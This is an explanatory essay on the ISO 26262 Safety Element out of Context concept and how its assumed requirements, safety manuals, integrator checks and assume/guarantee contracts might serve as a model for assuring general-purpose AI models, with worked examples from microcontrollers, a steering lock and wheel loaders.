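# The ISO 26262 Safety Element out of Context as a model for assuring general-purpose AI models

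## What is a safety element out of context?

A safety element out of context (SEooC) is a safety-related part that a supplier develops without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The term comes from ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle and develops the part to fit them. The integrator, the organisation that builds the part into a larger system and puts that system to use, must then check that the assumptions hold for the actual vehicle.

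Microcontrollers, the single-chip computers inside a car's control units, are the usual example. A chip maker may sell the same microcontroller to firms that make brakes, steering and battery systems, for use in cars the chip maker will never see. Schwierz and Forsberg (2018), in *Assurance Benefits of ISO 26262 compliant Microcontrollers for safety-critical Avionics*, examined three such chips, from NXP, STMicroelectronics and Texas Instruments, all aimed at the strictest safety level in the standard. They wanted to know whether avionics manufacturers could benefit from them too, even though aircraft are further still from the use the chip makers had in mind. Some makers do outline a possible use. Infineon's *32-bit TriCore™ AURIX™ TC3xx microcontroller* describes a design for the traction inverter, the unit that drives an electric car's motor, but includes a warning not to treat the design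 as a blueprint for a product.

### The normal order of work

A developer who follows ISO 26262 starts with the vehicle and works down to the parts. The developer first defines the item, which is the system or combination of systems that performs a vehicle-level function, such as braking or steering. According to Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, an item has at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator. Any system, component, piece of hardware or unit of software within the item is an element. The vocabulary in Part 1 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) gives a microcontroller as its example of a component.

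An electric steering lock, for example, holds the steering wheel of a parked car. Its developers first describe what the lock does, its operating modes, the conditions it has to work in and its connections to the rest of the vehicle. They then analyse its hazards, which are the ways a malfunction could hurt someone. The obvious hazard is that the lock engages while the car is moving and the driver cannot steer.

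The developers give each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (strictest). According to the trade magazine Power Systems Design, the level depends on how severe and how probable the injuries are and on how far people can control the situation. Its examples of level D are airbags, anti-lock brakes and power steering. For each hazard, the developers also set a safety goal, a top-level safety requirement for the item. For the lock, the goal would be that it never engages while the vehicle moves.

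The developers derive requirements for the elements from the safety goals, in growing technical detail, down to individual pieces of hardware and software. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), by the German electrical manufacturers' association ZVEI, analyzes the steering lock's software. One piece of software receives the car's speed over the internal network and passes it to the software that controls the lock. The analysis leads to a new requirement that the first piece of software may report a speed of zero only if the incoming message has passed a check that includes a sequence counter and a checksum. The developers must build and test that mechanism to ASIL D.

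Teams then test the hardware and software, assemble the elements into the item, and test the item in the vehicle. The result is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

An ASIL expresses how rigorously developers must meet a particular requirement, which comes from a hazard in a vehicle. People in the industry often forget the link to a hazard. David Ward, head of functional safety at the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, observed that they use the term too readily without its proper context (Ward (2024), in *Developments in ISO 26262*).

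### Starting without a vehicle

The maker of a generic part cannot begin this way, because the failures of its part have no fixed consequences. If ZVEI's speed software wrongly reports zero, the steering may lock at speed, which ZVEI rates unsafe. If it wrongly reports movement, the steering stays unlocked, which ZVEI rates safe. But if the same software were used in a function that unlocks the doors once a crashed car has come to rest, a false report of movement could trap the passengers. The hazards differ between the two uses, and the ASILs may too, even though the code and its errors are the same. Šljivo and colleagues make the general point that safety is a property of the system, so what matters for safety in one system may not matter in another.

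The supplier also cannot carry out the last steps of the process, which are testing the integrated item and validating safety in a complete vehicle. It can still test its own part, including against assumed conditions. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the supplier must declare which steps it has dropped or reduced, justify each omission or reduction, and explain how the part remains safe.

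ISO 26262 lets the supplier assume what it cannot find out. The 2018 vocabulary, which the Korean glossary *ISO 26262 용어* reproduces in part, defines an SEooC as a "safety-related element which is not developed in the context of a specific item". The supplier makes assumptions about the functional safety concept (the requirements normally derived from the safety goals) and about the system that will surround the element. From these it derives assumed safety requirements, which are the requirements it expects future items to place on the element. It then follows the usual process for developing hardware or software.

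Schwierz and Forsberg explain that the assumed requirements for a microcontroller shape the chip's internal safety architecture. This architecture consists of mechanisms that detect random hardware faults and then bring the chip into a safe state or signal the failure to other components. The chip maker also relies on the integrator to do certain things, and lists these assumptions of use in the chip's safety manual. Microchip, for example, requires integrators to fulfil all of its assumptions of use.

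An ASIL on such a part is therefore conditional. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 introduced the term "ASIL capability" for the ability of an item or element to meet *assumed* safety requirements at a given ASIL. A chip maker that advertises an ASIL D microcontroller can claim only this capability, since no vehicle has yet placed an ASIL D requirement on the chip. According to ZVEI, the buyer can rely on the stated level only if the environment that the supplier assumed matches the system the buyer is building.

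ISO allows an SEooC to be anything from a single hardware part to a combination of systems, and its own example is a generic wiper system for sale to several carmakers. The wiper system is not an item, even though it performs a function that any driver would recognise, because its supplier did not develop it for a particular vehicle, and how dangerous a wiper failure would be depends on the vehicle. The carmaker has to define the item and analyse its hazards, and the wiper system then becomes one of the item's elements.

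### Other routes to reuse

ISO 26262 offers two other ways to use an existing part in a new vehicle, and neither requires the part to have been designed for reuse.

The first is qualification, which suits an off-the-shelf part whose maker may never have followed ISO 26262. The integrator has to produce evidence that the part meets the requirements now placed on it. Part 8 of the standard contains the rules for qualifying software components and evaluating hardware elements. Ward thinks the existing approaches to software come from older habits, in which a designer saw a need at some point in the architecture and looked for a component to fill it. Manufacturers now want to bring in complex software such as Linux.

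ISO published ISO/PAS 8926 for such cases in February 2024, according to BSI's committee page, *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*. Under the draft text, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023), the integrator classifies the software by how much uncertainty there is about its development and how hard its complexity makes it to find faults. The class determines whether ordinary qualification is enough or the integrator must plan further safety activities. An organisation may also set an upper limit on complexity, above which using the software becomes unmanageable and the draft advises against it.

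The second route is to argue that a part is proven in use, with evidence from service on the road. ISO applies this argument only to a part whose definition and conditions of use are identical, or very nearly identical, to those of a part already in operation. Even a long, good record in one kind of car is therefore weak evidence for using the part in a different job.

An SEooC is distinctive because its supplier produces the safety evidence during development, before any customer's system exists, for uses the supplier can only predict. This does not reduce the scrutiny needed at integration. Ward lists the SEooC alongside parts from earlier projects and off-the-shelf software, and for all of them someone has to show that the part can fulfil the new design's requirements, at the right ASIL and with the right architectural properties. One such property is freedom from interference, which means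 that faults in one element do not spread to another and make it violate its own safety requirements.

### Editions of the standard

ISO published the first edition of ISO 26262 in November 2011 (catalogue entry for *Road vehicles*, ISO 2011). It adapted IEC 61508, a broader functional safety standard, to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. Part 10, which contains guidelines, is dated 2012, and its clause 9 already covered the SEooC (ISO 2012).

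Chip makers were slow to accept the idea. According to Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*, they often had no way of knowing how their parts would be used in a vehicle or what else would be connected to them, and many were highly critical of the standard in its early days. The conference paper *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) addressed the difficulty of applying the concept in a typical project, where carmaker, direct supplier and semiconductor company share the safety work. By the time the second edition was being prepared, Electronic Specifier thought that most component makers had learned to work with it.

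That second edition appeared in December 2018. It extended the standard to trucks, buses and motorcycles and added guidance for semiconductors. The contents list of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* shows that clause 9 of Part 10 still covers the SEooC, with one worked example each for a system, a hardware component and a software component. This clause is the best-known account of how to develop an SEooC, but Part 10 is only informative, which means it explains the standard without adding requirements. Where it conflicts with another part, the other part prevails.

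ISO 26262 as a whole is not a law either, and ZVEI points out that a vehicle can obtain type approval without complying with it. Most contracts with automotive electronics suppliers still require compliance, and ZVEI regards full compliance as the minimum for meeting the state of the art.

ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. *Road vehicles*, from the German standards body DIN, lists 21 October 2024 as the start of work on Part 3 and changes that part's title from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". On 14 October 2026 ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 10, which should close in early January 2027. The draft remains informative. Its public catalogue entry doesn't indicate whether the SEooC clause will change, so the 2018 text remains the reference. ISO opened the ballot on Part 8 the same day, and that draft still covers software qualification,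 hardware evaluation and the proven-in-use argument.

Ward expected publication in the last quarter of 2027 but cautioned that the date might move. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* also forecast publication in 2027 and predicted that the new version would add material on machine learning and align with ISO/PAS 8800, a separate document on AI in road vehicles.

The revision also has to account for a change in car design. Ward notes that when ISO conceived the standard, braking and steering were distinct systems that a developer could easily define as items. In newer designs, a few central computers run many functions together, and Ward asks what the item is now and how engineers should set the boundaries of their safety work.

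### The question for AI models

A similar uncertainty surrounds foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. EU law calls the corresponding category general-purpose AI models. The organisation that develops such a model and supplies it to others is its provider. An integrator, as before, builds the model into a larger system, usually inside a scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it instructions, memory, tools and permissions. The scaffold often makes the model an agent that can act on its own over many steps. The provider is in much the same position as the chip maker. The same model may summarise letters in one office and approve payments in another, and the same error would do very different harm in each. Could a provider supply a foundation model on the same terms as an SEooC, with published assumptions about its use that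 each integrator must check? Few authors have compared the cases directly, and ISO 26262 covers only road vehicles, so the parallel is an analogy that needs to be justified. The chip maker at least knows that its product will go into a car and can guess its likely functions, whereas a model's provider may not know which tools, data or tasks an integrator will connect to the model, and sometimes the integrator has not decided either.

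## How is such an element built, handed over and integrated?

The supplier of an SEooC begins by assuming what the element will do, where it ends and which safety goals the vehicle will have. These assumptions differ between the three kinds of element in Part 10's examples. The maker of a complete system, such as the electric parking system in *Systematic application of ISO 26262 on a SEooC* (2015), needs assumptions about the rest of the vehicle. A chip maker needs them about the circuit around the chip and the software that will run on it. HCC Embedded sells a TCP/IP stack, software that lets a device communicate over a network. Its chief executive, Dave Hughes, wrote in Electronic Design that the assumptions for such a stack might include the type of microcontroller and the presence of a timer and a real-time operating system. According to the 2015 paper, the standard lacks a systematic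 process for applying the concept, so much of the practical detail comes from suppliers' own documents.

### What the supplier assumes

David Lopez, a functional safety manager at NXP, told Electronic Specifier that a chip maker first has to understand the safety goals and turn them into assumptions. Michael Frese of Renesas said in the same article that the carmaker or its direct supplier must define those goals, because a component company does not deliver the whole system. Renesas designed its safety elements around certain use cases and confirmed its assumptions with carmakers and their direct suppliers at the start of development. An element developed out of context may therefore still depend heavily on conversations with likely buyers.

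STMicroelectronics' *Safety Manual for SPC570S family* (2015), which covers microcontrollers for functions up to ASIL D, contains a typical assumed safety goal. The company could not know which functions its customers would build, so it wrote the goal about the chip itself. The chip must not be outside its safe states for 10 milliseconds or longer, unless the customer's software has configured it to be. It is in a safe state when it is unpowered, in reset, working correctly or explicitly signalling an internal error. The 10 milliseconds are the assumed fault-tolerant time interval, which is how long the system can keep running after a fault in the chip before the system becomes hazardous. The true interval depends on the function, and STMicroelectronics calls its own figure a conservative rule of thumb.

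The supplier derives the assumed safety requirements from such a goal and gives them an ASIL. In Electronic Design, Hughes argues against building everything to ASIL D so that customers can use the element anywhere, mainly because an ASIL D component is expensive to build, and also to adapt and maintain in an item that needs only ASIL A. The process is also hard to relax later. A team can drop individual steps, but it cannot easily downgrade traceability, the record that links every requirement to its design, code and tests. Many suppliers aim lower than ASIL D. Texas Instruments states that one of its hardware components "aids in achieving systematic integrity up to ASIL-B", which leaves the integrator to achieve the rest.

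The supplier also has to assume a design for whatever surrounds the element. Texas Instruments (2023) explains that a chip can support functional safety independently of its end use only if the supplier makes several assumptions about the system. For one group of processors, the company assumes that the power supply or another external device can detect when the processor has stopped responding. The usual solution is a watchdog, a timer that raises an alarm unless the processor regularly sends it a signal. The watchdog has to be outside the processor because a processor that has stopped completely cannot report its own failure.

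Some assumptions of use cover gaps in the element's own protection that the supplier could not close, or chose not to. Renesas lists assumptions about the use case and about protection that the wider system will provide, such as end-to-end checks on messages. Where its software implements a safety mechanism only in part, Renesas documents the unfinished part as an assumption of use, and the integrator has to finish it. In its advice on safety analysis, ZVEI describes how developers sometimes find a problem that they cannot solve within the software's architecture and then have to turn it into a requirement on whoever uses the software.

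### Development and handover

With the assumptions in place, HCC developed its stack under the ordinary software rules in Part 6, with full traceability. Intertek lists the analyses a supplier carries out, including a study of how each part can fail and the effects of each failure, and a search for single causes that could disable several safeguards at once. The supplier then validates the element by showing that it fulfils its safety requirements under the assumed conditions.

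For a chip, the central analysis is the failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). It estimates how often the parts of the chip will fail and what share of the dangerous failures the safety mechanisms will catch. STMicroelectronics based its FMEDA on customers meeting the assumptions in the manual, some of which are numerical. For instance, it assumed that the customer's software keeps the configuration registers locked at least 90% of the time, and that the unit protecting the memory is on for about 99% of the time during safety tasks. The published failure figures therefore depend on the customer meeting these assumptions.

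The supplier collects the argument and evidence in a safety case, which, according to ZVEI, has to show that the element fulfils its assumed safety requirements. At the higher ASILs, an assessor sufficiently independent of the developers also has to judge whether they have achieved functional safety. When ZVEI wrote its guideline in 2020, no established scheme existed for qualifying such assessors, and the industry relied on their experience and reputation.

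The integrator mostly works from the safety manual. It contains the assumed requirements and environment, instructions for integrating the element, and the checks the integrator has to make. Suppliers may hand over other material too. HCC provides a test suite for checking that the software behaves the same after integration as it did during HCC's development. STMicroelectronics provides its failure rates and FMEDA report on request to customers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement.

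Eclipse S-CORE's *Platform Safety Manual*, a draft for an open-source software platform for vehicles, is structured like a typical manual. It has sections for assumed safety requirements, assumptions about the environment and the user, the safety concept and known faults. The draft lists about 90 assumptions of use marked as valid, but the section on assumed safety requirements contains only an instruction to list them there. Integrators can therefore find most of what the project requires of them in the manual, but not yet what the platform will do.

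Eclipse S-CORE sits in the middle of a software stack, so its assumptions apply both to its suppliers and to its users. Its *SW-platform Assumptions* contains 21 of them. The operating system's supplier, for example, must list the system's safe functions and assumptions of use. The integrator must check that those functions match the ones S-CORE needs and that S-CORE fulfils the operating system's assumptions. A platform can also satisfy some assumptions itself. One S-CORE module, which reads data files, needs input that hardware faults or lower-grade software have not corrupted. Another part of the platform ensures this, so the assumption matters only to an integrator who uses the module alone.

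A safety manual also has to make clear which of its statements are binding. Microchip's *Assumptions of Use* consists mostly of recommendations, with numbered tags on the assumptions that the integrator must verify and fulfil. In *Abbreviations and Definitions*, "shall" marks an obligation and "should" a recommendation. But *System-level Hardware Safety Requirements*, which integrators are responsible for complying with, includes the assumption that "all supplies should have proper bypass caps" (small capacitors that steady the chip's power supply). A reader who applied the definitions strictly could take this as advice. The assumption is also hard to verify because the entry does not define "proper".

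### What the integrator does

The integrator has already done its own hazard analysis when it takes up the element. According to ZVEI, it must then compare the element's assumed safety requirements with those it has derived for the real system, and make sure that the system meets the assumptions of use. It must also follow the instructions in the safety manual and justify any departure from them.

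The integrator compares requirements to establish whether the element meets the vehicle's needs, and checks the assumptions of use to establish whether the vehicle provides the conditions the element depends on. An element can pass one check and fail the other. For example, a microcontroller developed to ASIL D may offer every safety function that a braking system needs, but the integrator cannot rely on its ASIL D capability if the circuit board lacks a watchdog that the chip maker assumed.

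ZVEI expects that the integrator will typically have to write additional safety functions into its own application. It holds the integrator responsible for ensuring that the element and the application together do not violate the safety goals. It also warns that people who decide to use an SEooC can easily overlook the effort of integrating it.

Next, according to Hughes, the integrator verifies that the element runs correctly on the target hardware and then tests it as part of the item. Eclipse S-CORE requires integrators to run the project's tests on their own combination of operating system and hardware, or to argue that existing results are equivalent. They may skip this if they use the complete platform on a combination that the project has already tested. The project does not know which combination a customer will choose, so its own results cover only the combinations it has tested.

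### A microcontroller in a steering lock

The SPC570S manual is 61 pages long and contains 131 statements labelled "Assumption". Of these, 113 concern the software that the customer will run on the chip and 12 concern external devices. The other six cover general matters such as how quickly the system responds to a fault. Some are brief:

- "Debugging is disabled in the field" while the chip performs safety-relevant functions.
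- "Run-time errors are handled in a time shorter than the FTTI", the fault-tolerant time interval.
- "An external watchdog exists to detect failures completely disabling" the chip.

The count of 131 labelled assumptions only approximates the integrator's duties. Many of the assumptions apply only if the integrator uses a particular part of the chip, some are alternatives to each other, and a few just describe how the chip works. Some conditions are not labelled as assumptions, including a temperature profile for the chip's whole life.

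Suppose a company builds the electric steering lock from ZVEI's example around one of these chips. STMicroelectronics designed the chip for functions in which it may stop producing output or report an error when a fault occurs. The lock qualifies because its safe state is to stay unlocked. The lock requires ASIL D, which the chip supports.

The developers then have to check the timing. The time the chip needs to report a failure is the sum of three parts:

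failure indication time = detection time + processing time + signalling time

If the chip loses its main clock signal, detection takes about 20 microseconds. Processing takes at most ten cycles of a 16 MHz clock, or about 0.6 microseconds, and signalling takes up to 64 microseconds in the faster settings. The total is about 85 microseconds, which leaves the rest of the lock more than 9.9 of the 10 milliseconds to react. But some faults are detected only when the customer's software runs a self-test. If the developers repeat that test every 8 milliseconds, detection alone may take that long, leaving the lock less than 2 milliseconds. The developers must also check whether 10 milliseconds is the right limit for this lock, which depends on how fast its bolt moves.

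Several assumptions then become design decisions. While the chip is unpowered or in reset, its output pins may be in a high-impedance state, in which the chip does not drive them to a definite voltage. STMicroelectronics assumes that if this state is unsafe for the application, the customer adds resistors that pull the pins to a fixed level. The developers would choose that level so that an undriven pin never causes the lock to engage. They would also add the external watchdog and a device that monitors the chip's error pins and puts the lock into a safe state when the pins signal a fault.

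The software has to switch on some of the chip's protection. The chip has two processor cores that run the same program two clock cycles apart, and it signals a fault if their results differ. The application must check that this arrangement is active before it starts any safety function. Most reactions to faults are off when the chip starts, so the software must configure them. The start-up self-test is also off in the factory settings. A customer who left these settings unchanged would be using an ASIL D microcontroller without some of the mechanisms its ASIL depends on.

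ZVEI requires a message check before the lock may act on a reported speed of zero. The chip's interface to the in-vehicle network has no safety mechanisms beyond those of the network protocol, so the chip's manual assumes that the customer's software adds a fault-tolerant layer, typically with a checksum, a sequence counter and an identifier for the sender. A single piece of software can satisfy both ZVEI's requirement and the manual's assumption.

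A microcontroller cannot check whether the speed was correct when another control unit sent it. ZVEI concludes that the signal must arrive with ASIL D integrity, and refers the matter back to the designers of the wider system. The integrator must also include the failure rates of the watchdog and the other external devices in its own calculations, because the chip maker's FMEDA leaves them out.

### When an assumption does not hold

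One assumption about the SPC570S is that it never runs for more than 12 hours without a start-up reset. A taxi with drivers on consecutive shifts might exceed that. The limit matters because many of the checks for hidden faults run at start-up, and the system has to check for the permanent loss of a necessary safety mechanism at least once per driving cycle. Restarting the chip in the middle of a trip to stay within the limit would conflict with another assumption, that resets in normal operation happen only in response to an error. The chip can also run its self-tests on request during operation, but an unwanted self-test violates the chip's safety goal, so the developers would have to control the timing carefully.

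STMicroelectronics and Microchip give integrators almost the same instructions for such cases. The integrator may show that a different solution is similarly effective, or that the issue is irrelevant, for instance because the application does not use that part of the chip. Otherwise it must estimate how much the deviation raises the failure rate and reduces the measures of fault detection. If it does none of this, the supplier's FMEDA is no longer valid for the integrator's product.

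Such an estimate makes sense for hardware, because components wear out and engineers can assign them a failure rate. ZVEI points out that software does not fail with a certain probability, and that a software fault either leads to the violation of a safety requirement or does not. If an assumption about a software element is broken, the integrator therefore has to show that the assumption is irrelevant, find an equivalent measure, or change something, and cannot just add a few failures per billion hours to an estimate.

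The integrator may change the system around the element. ZVEI advises that if the requirements do not match or the system does not meet the assumptions of use, the integrator must implement additional safety measures or treat the element as unsuitable. Anyone considering the SPC570S for a steering system with no mechanical connection between the wheel and the road would face this choice. Such a system has to keep working after a fault, but the chip's safe states include being in reset and having no power. The designers could add a second channel that takes over when the first one stops. If that is too expensive or complex, they need a different chip.

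The integrator can also have the element itself changed, which is more practical for software than for a finished chip. HCC creates a separate copy of its TCP/IP stack for each customer's item, including all the process documents. It can then adapt one copy without affecting the others, and the item's manufacturer can approve each change. But HCC has to make any change separately in every copy that needs it, Hughes writes in Electronic Design. S-CORE, as an open-source project, suggests that integrators contribute the necessary changes to the common code. In either case, somebody has to work out which earlier evidence still applies. Hughes argues that this is possible only if the developers kept full traceability from the start.

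All of these remedies are easier before the integrator has settled its design, so a supplier has good reason to confirm its assumptions with customers early, as Renesas did.

### Functions that the integrator does not need

A generic element usually does more than a particular vehicle needs. The supplier developed the extra functions deliberately and to the stated ASIL, so it considers them part of a qualified product. For the integrator, they may be undesired functionality, because its project has no requirement for them and they could still run by mistake.

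ISO 26262 allows the integrator to leave unspecified functions in the element. Under clause 10.4.6 of Part 6, which ZVEI quotes, assuring that these functions are deactivated is "an acceptable means of compliance". The integrator has to support this with evidence. It can monitor the order in which the program runs, or make sure that its application calls only the functions it needs and passes them correct parameters. It can also measure which interface functions the application uses, or let the compiler leave unused library functions out of the finished program. ZVEI also wants the integrator to argue that it knows about the surplus functions and that using the generic element has greater benefits than using a made-to-measure version.

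Removing the code produces a special version of the element for one project. That version loses the part of the element's qualification that rests on its use in many projects with different purposes, so the integrator would have less reason to trust the remaining code. Removal may still look safer because it leaves the integrator less code to worry about, and according to ZVEI, aviation projects require it.

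Hughes takes the opposite view in Electronic Design, arguing that the integrator must remove components it does not need so that it does not have to run integration tests on them. For example, a car part that communicates only through the network protocol TCP does not need the module that handles UDP, another protocol. HCC can take this position because it developed each module as a separate SEooC with its own requirements and tests, so leaving out the UDP module does not affect the evidence for the TCP module. Changes inside a module, however, require a new set of tests linked to the new requirements and assumptions. Whether an element stays qualified after a component is removed therefore depends largely on how the supplier divided the element into modules.

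An integrator cannot remove circuits from a chip. The SPC570S has a factory test mode in which several of the safety mechanisms can be bypassed. STMicroelectronics assumes that this mode is off whenever the chip performs safety-relevant functions, and advises customers to connect the test pin to ground. The chip signals a fault if it enters test mode anyway. Some error inputs guard against unwanted activation of the test circuits, and customers must leave these inputs on even if their application has no other use for them.

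## When does a claim made under assumptions hold for the whole system?

The supplier of an SEooC makes a conditional claim, which computer scientists call a contract. A safety contract is a pair (A, G), where A is the set of assumptions about a component's environment and G is the set of guarantees about the component that hold if those assumptions are true. In a safety manual, the assumptions of use belong to A and the assumed safety requirements belong to G.

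### The logic of a contract

The theory grew out of a problem that aircraft and car manufacturers had from the 1980s, when they bought whole subsystems from suppliers and found some errors only when they put the subsystems together. In *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) wanted to let separate teams design parts of a system at the same time and still know that the parts would fit.

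They define contracts in terms of runs. A run is one possible history of everything that goes into and comes out of a component. A is then the set of runs in which the environment behaves as assumed, and G is the set of runs in which the guarantee holds. If M is the set of runs that the actual component allows, the component satisfies its contract when

M ∩ A ⊆ G

A component satisfies its contract when every run it allows that fits the assumptions also fits the guarantee. Runs that break the assumptions do not count, so a microcontroller whose maker assumes an external watchdog can satisfy its contract and still hang forever on a board without one.

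The integrator therefore needs two more facts. Let E be the set of runs that can occur in the real vehicle, and R the set of runs that meet the vehicle's safety requirement. If E lies within A and G lies within R, then

M ∩ E ⊆ M ∩ A ⊆ G ⊆ R

and the component meets the requirement in the vehicle. The supplier provides the evidence for the middle step. The integrator's checks of the assumptions and the requirements provide the rest. If either check fails, the system may still be safe for some other reason, but the supplier's evidence no longer shows it.

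Under this definition, a component can also satisfy a contract that is useless to the buyer. The more the supplier assumes, the fewer runs there are in which the component must meet the guarantee. If A is empty, every component satisfies the contract, whatever G contains.

One component can replace another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Benveniste and colleagues call this dominance: (A, G) dominates (A′, G′) when A contains A′ and G lies within G′. Suppose a chip signals faults within 85 microseconds and needs an external watchdog. A chip that signals them within 50 microseconds and needs the same watchdog can replace it. If the faster chip also needs a second power supply, the integrator must first check that the board has one.

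Contracts also combine. Two components together guarantee G₁ ∩ G₂, and their joint assumption is

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The last term removes from the joint assumption whatever one component already guarantees to the other. In the steering lock, the control software assumes that each speed message has been checked, and the communication software guarantees that check, so the pair no longer needs the rest of the car to provide it.

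Combining contracts can also expose assumptions about the system as a whole. Benveniste and colleagues give the example of a control unit and a monitoring unit that steps in when the control unit fails. The combined contract assumes that the two units never fail together. Neither unit's maker could justify this assumption alone, because a shared power supply, for example, might cause both to fail at once.

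### One controller in two wheel loaders

Šljivo and colleagues adapted contracts to reusable elements by dividing the contracts into strong and weak ones. Every system that uses an element must meet the assumptions of its strong contracts. A weak contract adds a guarantee that holds if the system also meets further assumptions. Integrators who do not need that guarantee can ignore the weak contract.

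Their example is a controller for the lifting arm of a wheel loader, a construction machine that carries loads in a bucket. When the driver presses a button, the controller moves the arm to a recorded position. Moving the control lever stops it. The researchers considered two hazards: the arm might move unintentionally, or the controller might keep working during a hydraulic leak, which can produce a flammable mist. They derived six assumed safety requirements, five at ASIL B and one at ASIL A.

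Under one strong contract, the integrator must set a speed limit of at most 20 km/h, and the controller switches itself off above that limit. Under another, the integrator sets a timer to between 1 and 1.2 times the fully loaded arm's rise time. If a movement takes longer than the timer allows, the controller switches itself off, because the delay may mean a leak.

One of the weak contracts, on accuracy, assumes that the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians, the mechanism moving the arm adds an error of at most 0.01 and the recorded position adds none. If the controller's own command is accurate to 0.01, the arm then stops within 0.04 radians of its target, or about 2.3 degrees. The three errors add up to exactly the tolerance in the requirement, so an integrator with a worse sensor cannot rely on this contract.

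Šljivo and colleagues then reused the controller in two machines from the same product line. The timer ranges below follow from the contract and the speed of each arm.

| | Gigant loader | Small loader |
|---|---|---|
| Place of work | Closed construction sites | Often outside construction sites |
| Time to raise the loaded arm | About 10 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Speed limit for the controller | 20 km/h | 10 km/h |
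| Permitted timer setting | About 10 to 12 seconds | About 5 to 6 seconds |
| Stopping accuracy relevant to safety | No | Yes |
| Accuracy contract holds | No | Yes |

The accuracy contract fails in the Gigant, but this is not a safety problem because the machine works in a controlled area on tasks that need little precision, where an arm that stops in slightly the wrong place is not a hazard. The small loader works in less controlled places and needs precision. Its contract holds because it has a better angle sensor and an error-detecting code that protects the recorded position.

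Another weak contract fails in both machines. It guarantees that the controller never issues a wrong command if the sensor reading and the recorded position are never wrong. Ensuring that they are never wrong would have been too expensive even in the small loader, where the accuracy contract already covered the requirement. The final safety arguments cover four of the six requirements for the Gigant and all six for the small loader.

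The two loaders need different settings as well as different arguments. If someone copied the Gigant's timer setting to the small loader, the controller could keep working during a leak for about twice as long as the contract permits.

A written contract can still be wrong. One of the strong contracts is meant to make the controller switch off when an input is out of range, such as an arm angle above 3 radians, but it also assumes that the angle is between 0 and 3 radians. Under Benveniste and colleagues' definition, a guarantee covers only the runs that fit the assumptions, so on a strict reading the contract gives no protection against an angle outside that range. Deleting the ranges from the assumptions would fix this, because the controller would then have to handle bad inputs. Contracts for other protective mechanisms can contain the same mistake, because those mechanisms are there to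 handle conditions that a designer would normally assume won't occur.

### The cost of a false assumption

An integrator may be only fairly sure that an assumption is true, or may know that it holds most of the time but not always. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (Hodge, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) adds a level of confidence to each guarantee. In its example, a sensor measures air pressure to within 0.1%, with 99% confidence, if the temperature is above −20 °C. The confidence figure does not cover colder conditions, so the integrator also needs to know how likely those are.

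The total probability of harm has one part for when the assumptions hold and another for when they do not. The supplier's evidence covers only the first. If nothing is known about the second, a cautious analyst supposes that a false assumption always leads to harm. Treating every failure as harmful too gives an upper bound:

P(harm) ≤ P(not A) + P(A) × P(failure given A)

Bishop (2015) gave the bound in this form in a mailing-list discussion of statistical testing and warned that the result is poor unless one is really sure of the assumptions.

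Take an invented component that fails once in 10,000 uses under assumptions that hold 99% of the time. The bound is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.010099

or about 1%. Some 99% of that comes from the assumptions. Making the component ten times more reliable lowers the bound by less than 0.01 percentage points. Raising the probability of the assumptions to 99.9% lowers it to about 0.11%. A supplier could therefore spend heavily on better tests of the component and hardly change what the integrator can claim.

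Long lists of assumptions make this worse. If a component depends on 100 assumptions and each has a 99.9% chance of holding, the chance that at least one is false may be as high as 10%.

The bound is pessimistic because a false assumption often causes no harm. If only one violation in 100 led to harm in the example, the total would be about 0.02% instead of 1%. An integrator can reduce the risk by making the assumption hold more often or by building a system that tolerates its violation. To claim the lower figure, however, the integrator needs evidence about how the system behaves outside the supplier's conditions.

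The 1% could mean that one circuit board in 100 lacks the watchdog, or that there is a 1% chance the designers forgot it on every board. The bound for a single car is the same either way. In the second case, though, if the defect exists, the whole fleet would have it, and adding a duplicate of the same board would not help.

*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) adds probabilities to contracts by allowing some inputs to vary at random. It shows that these contracts can still be combined, so engineers can analyse a system's reliability part by part. Someone still has to supply the input probabilities, which depend on where and how people use the system.

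### A guarantee for each situation

Some components do not have a clear boundary between conditions in which they work and conditions in which they fail. A camera-based pedestrian detector, for example, may perform differently in rain, fog and darkness. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, replace the single guarantee with one for each situation, such as rain at night. The assumptions become estimates of how often each situation occurs, and the overall guarantee is an average weighted by these estimates:

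P(success) = sum over all situations s of P(s) × P(success given s)

The researchers tested this method on an object detector, using a public collection of road images. The detector found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, a success rate of 65.3%. The rate was 65.0% in clear daylight and about 58% on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found only 5 of 22 people, and the method estimates a success rate of 25%. The method in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each situation, so that a few observations do not produce an extreme result. The data contained only one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed. The method estimates a success rate of 33% for that situation instead of zero, with a very high stated uncertainty.

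Twenty-two people are a small sample, and some may have appeared in the same image, but a detector with a true success rate of 65% would very rarely find as few as 5 of 22 people if the cases were independent. Suppose an integrator's vehicles met 30% of their pedestrians in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest in clear daylight. On these estimates, the detector would find about 53% of them, so a supplier's overall figure of 65% would be too high for those vehicles even if the supplier had measured it correctly.

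The weighted average in the study was the same as the ordinary overall rate, but its uncertainty was 15 to 25 times as large, depending on the type of object. The ordinary calculation pools all the observations, which hides how little data there is for rare situations, and it ignores uncertainty about how often each situation occurs.

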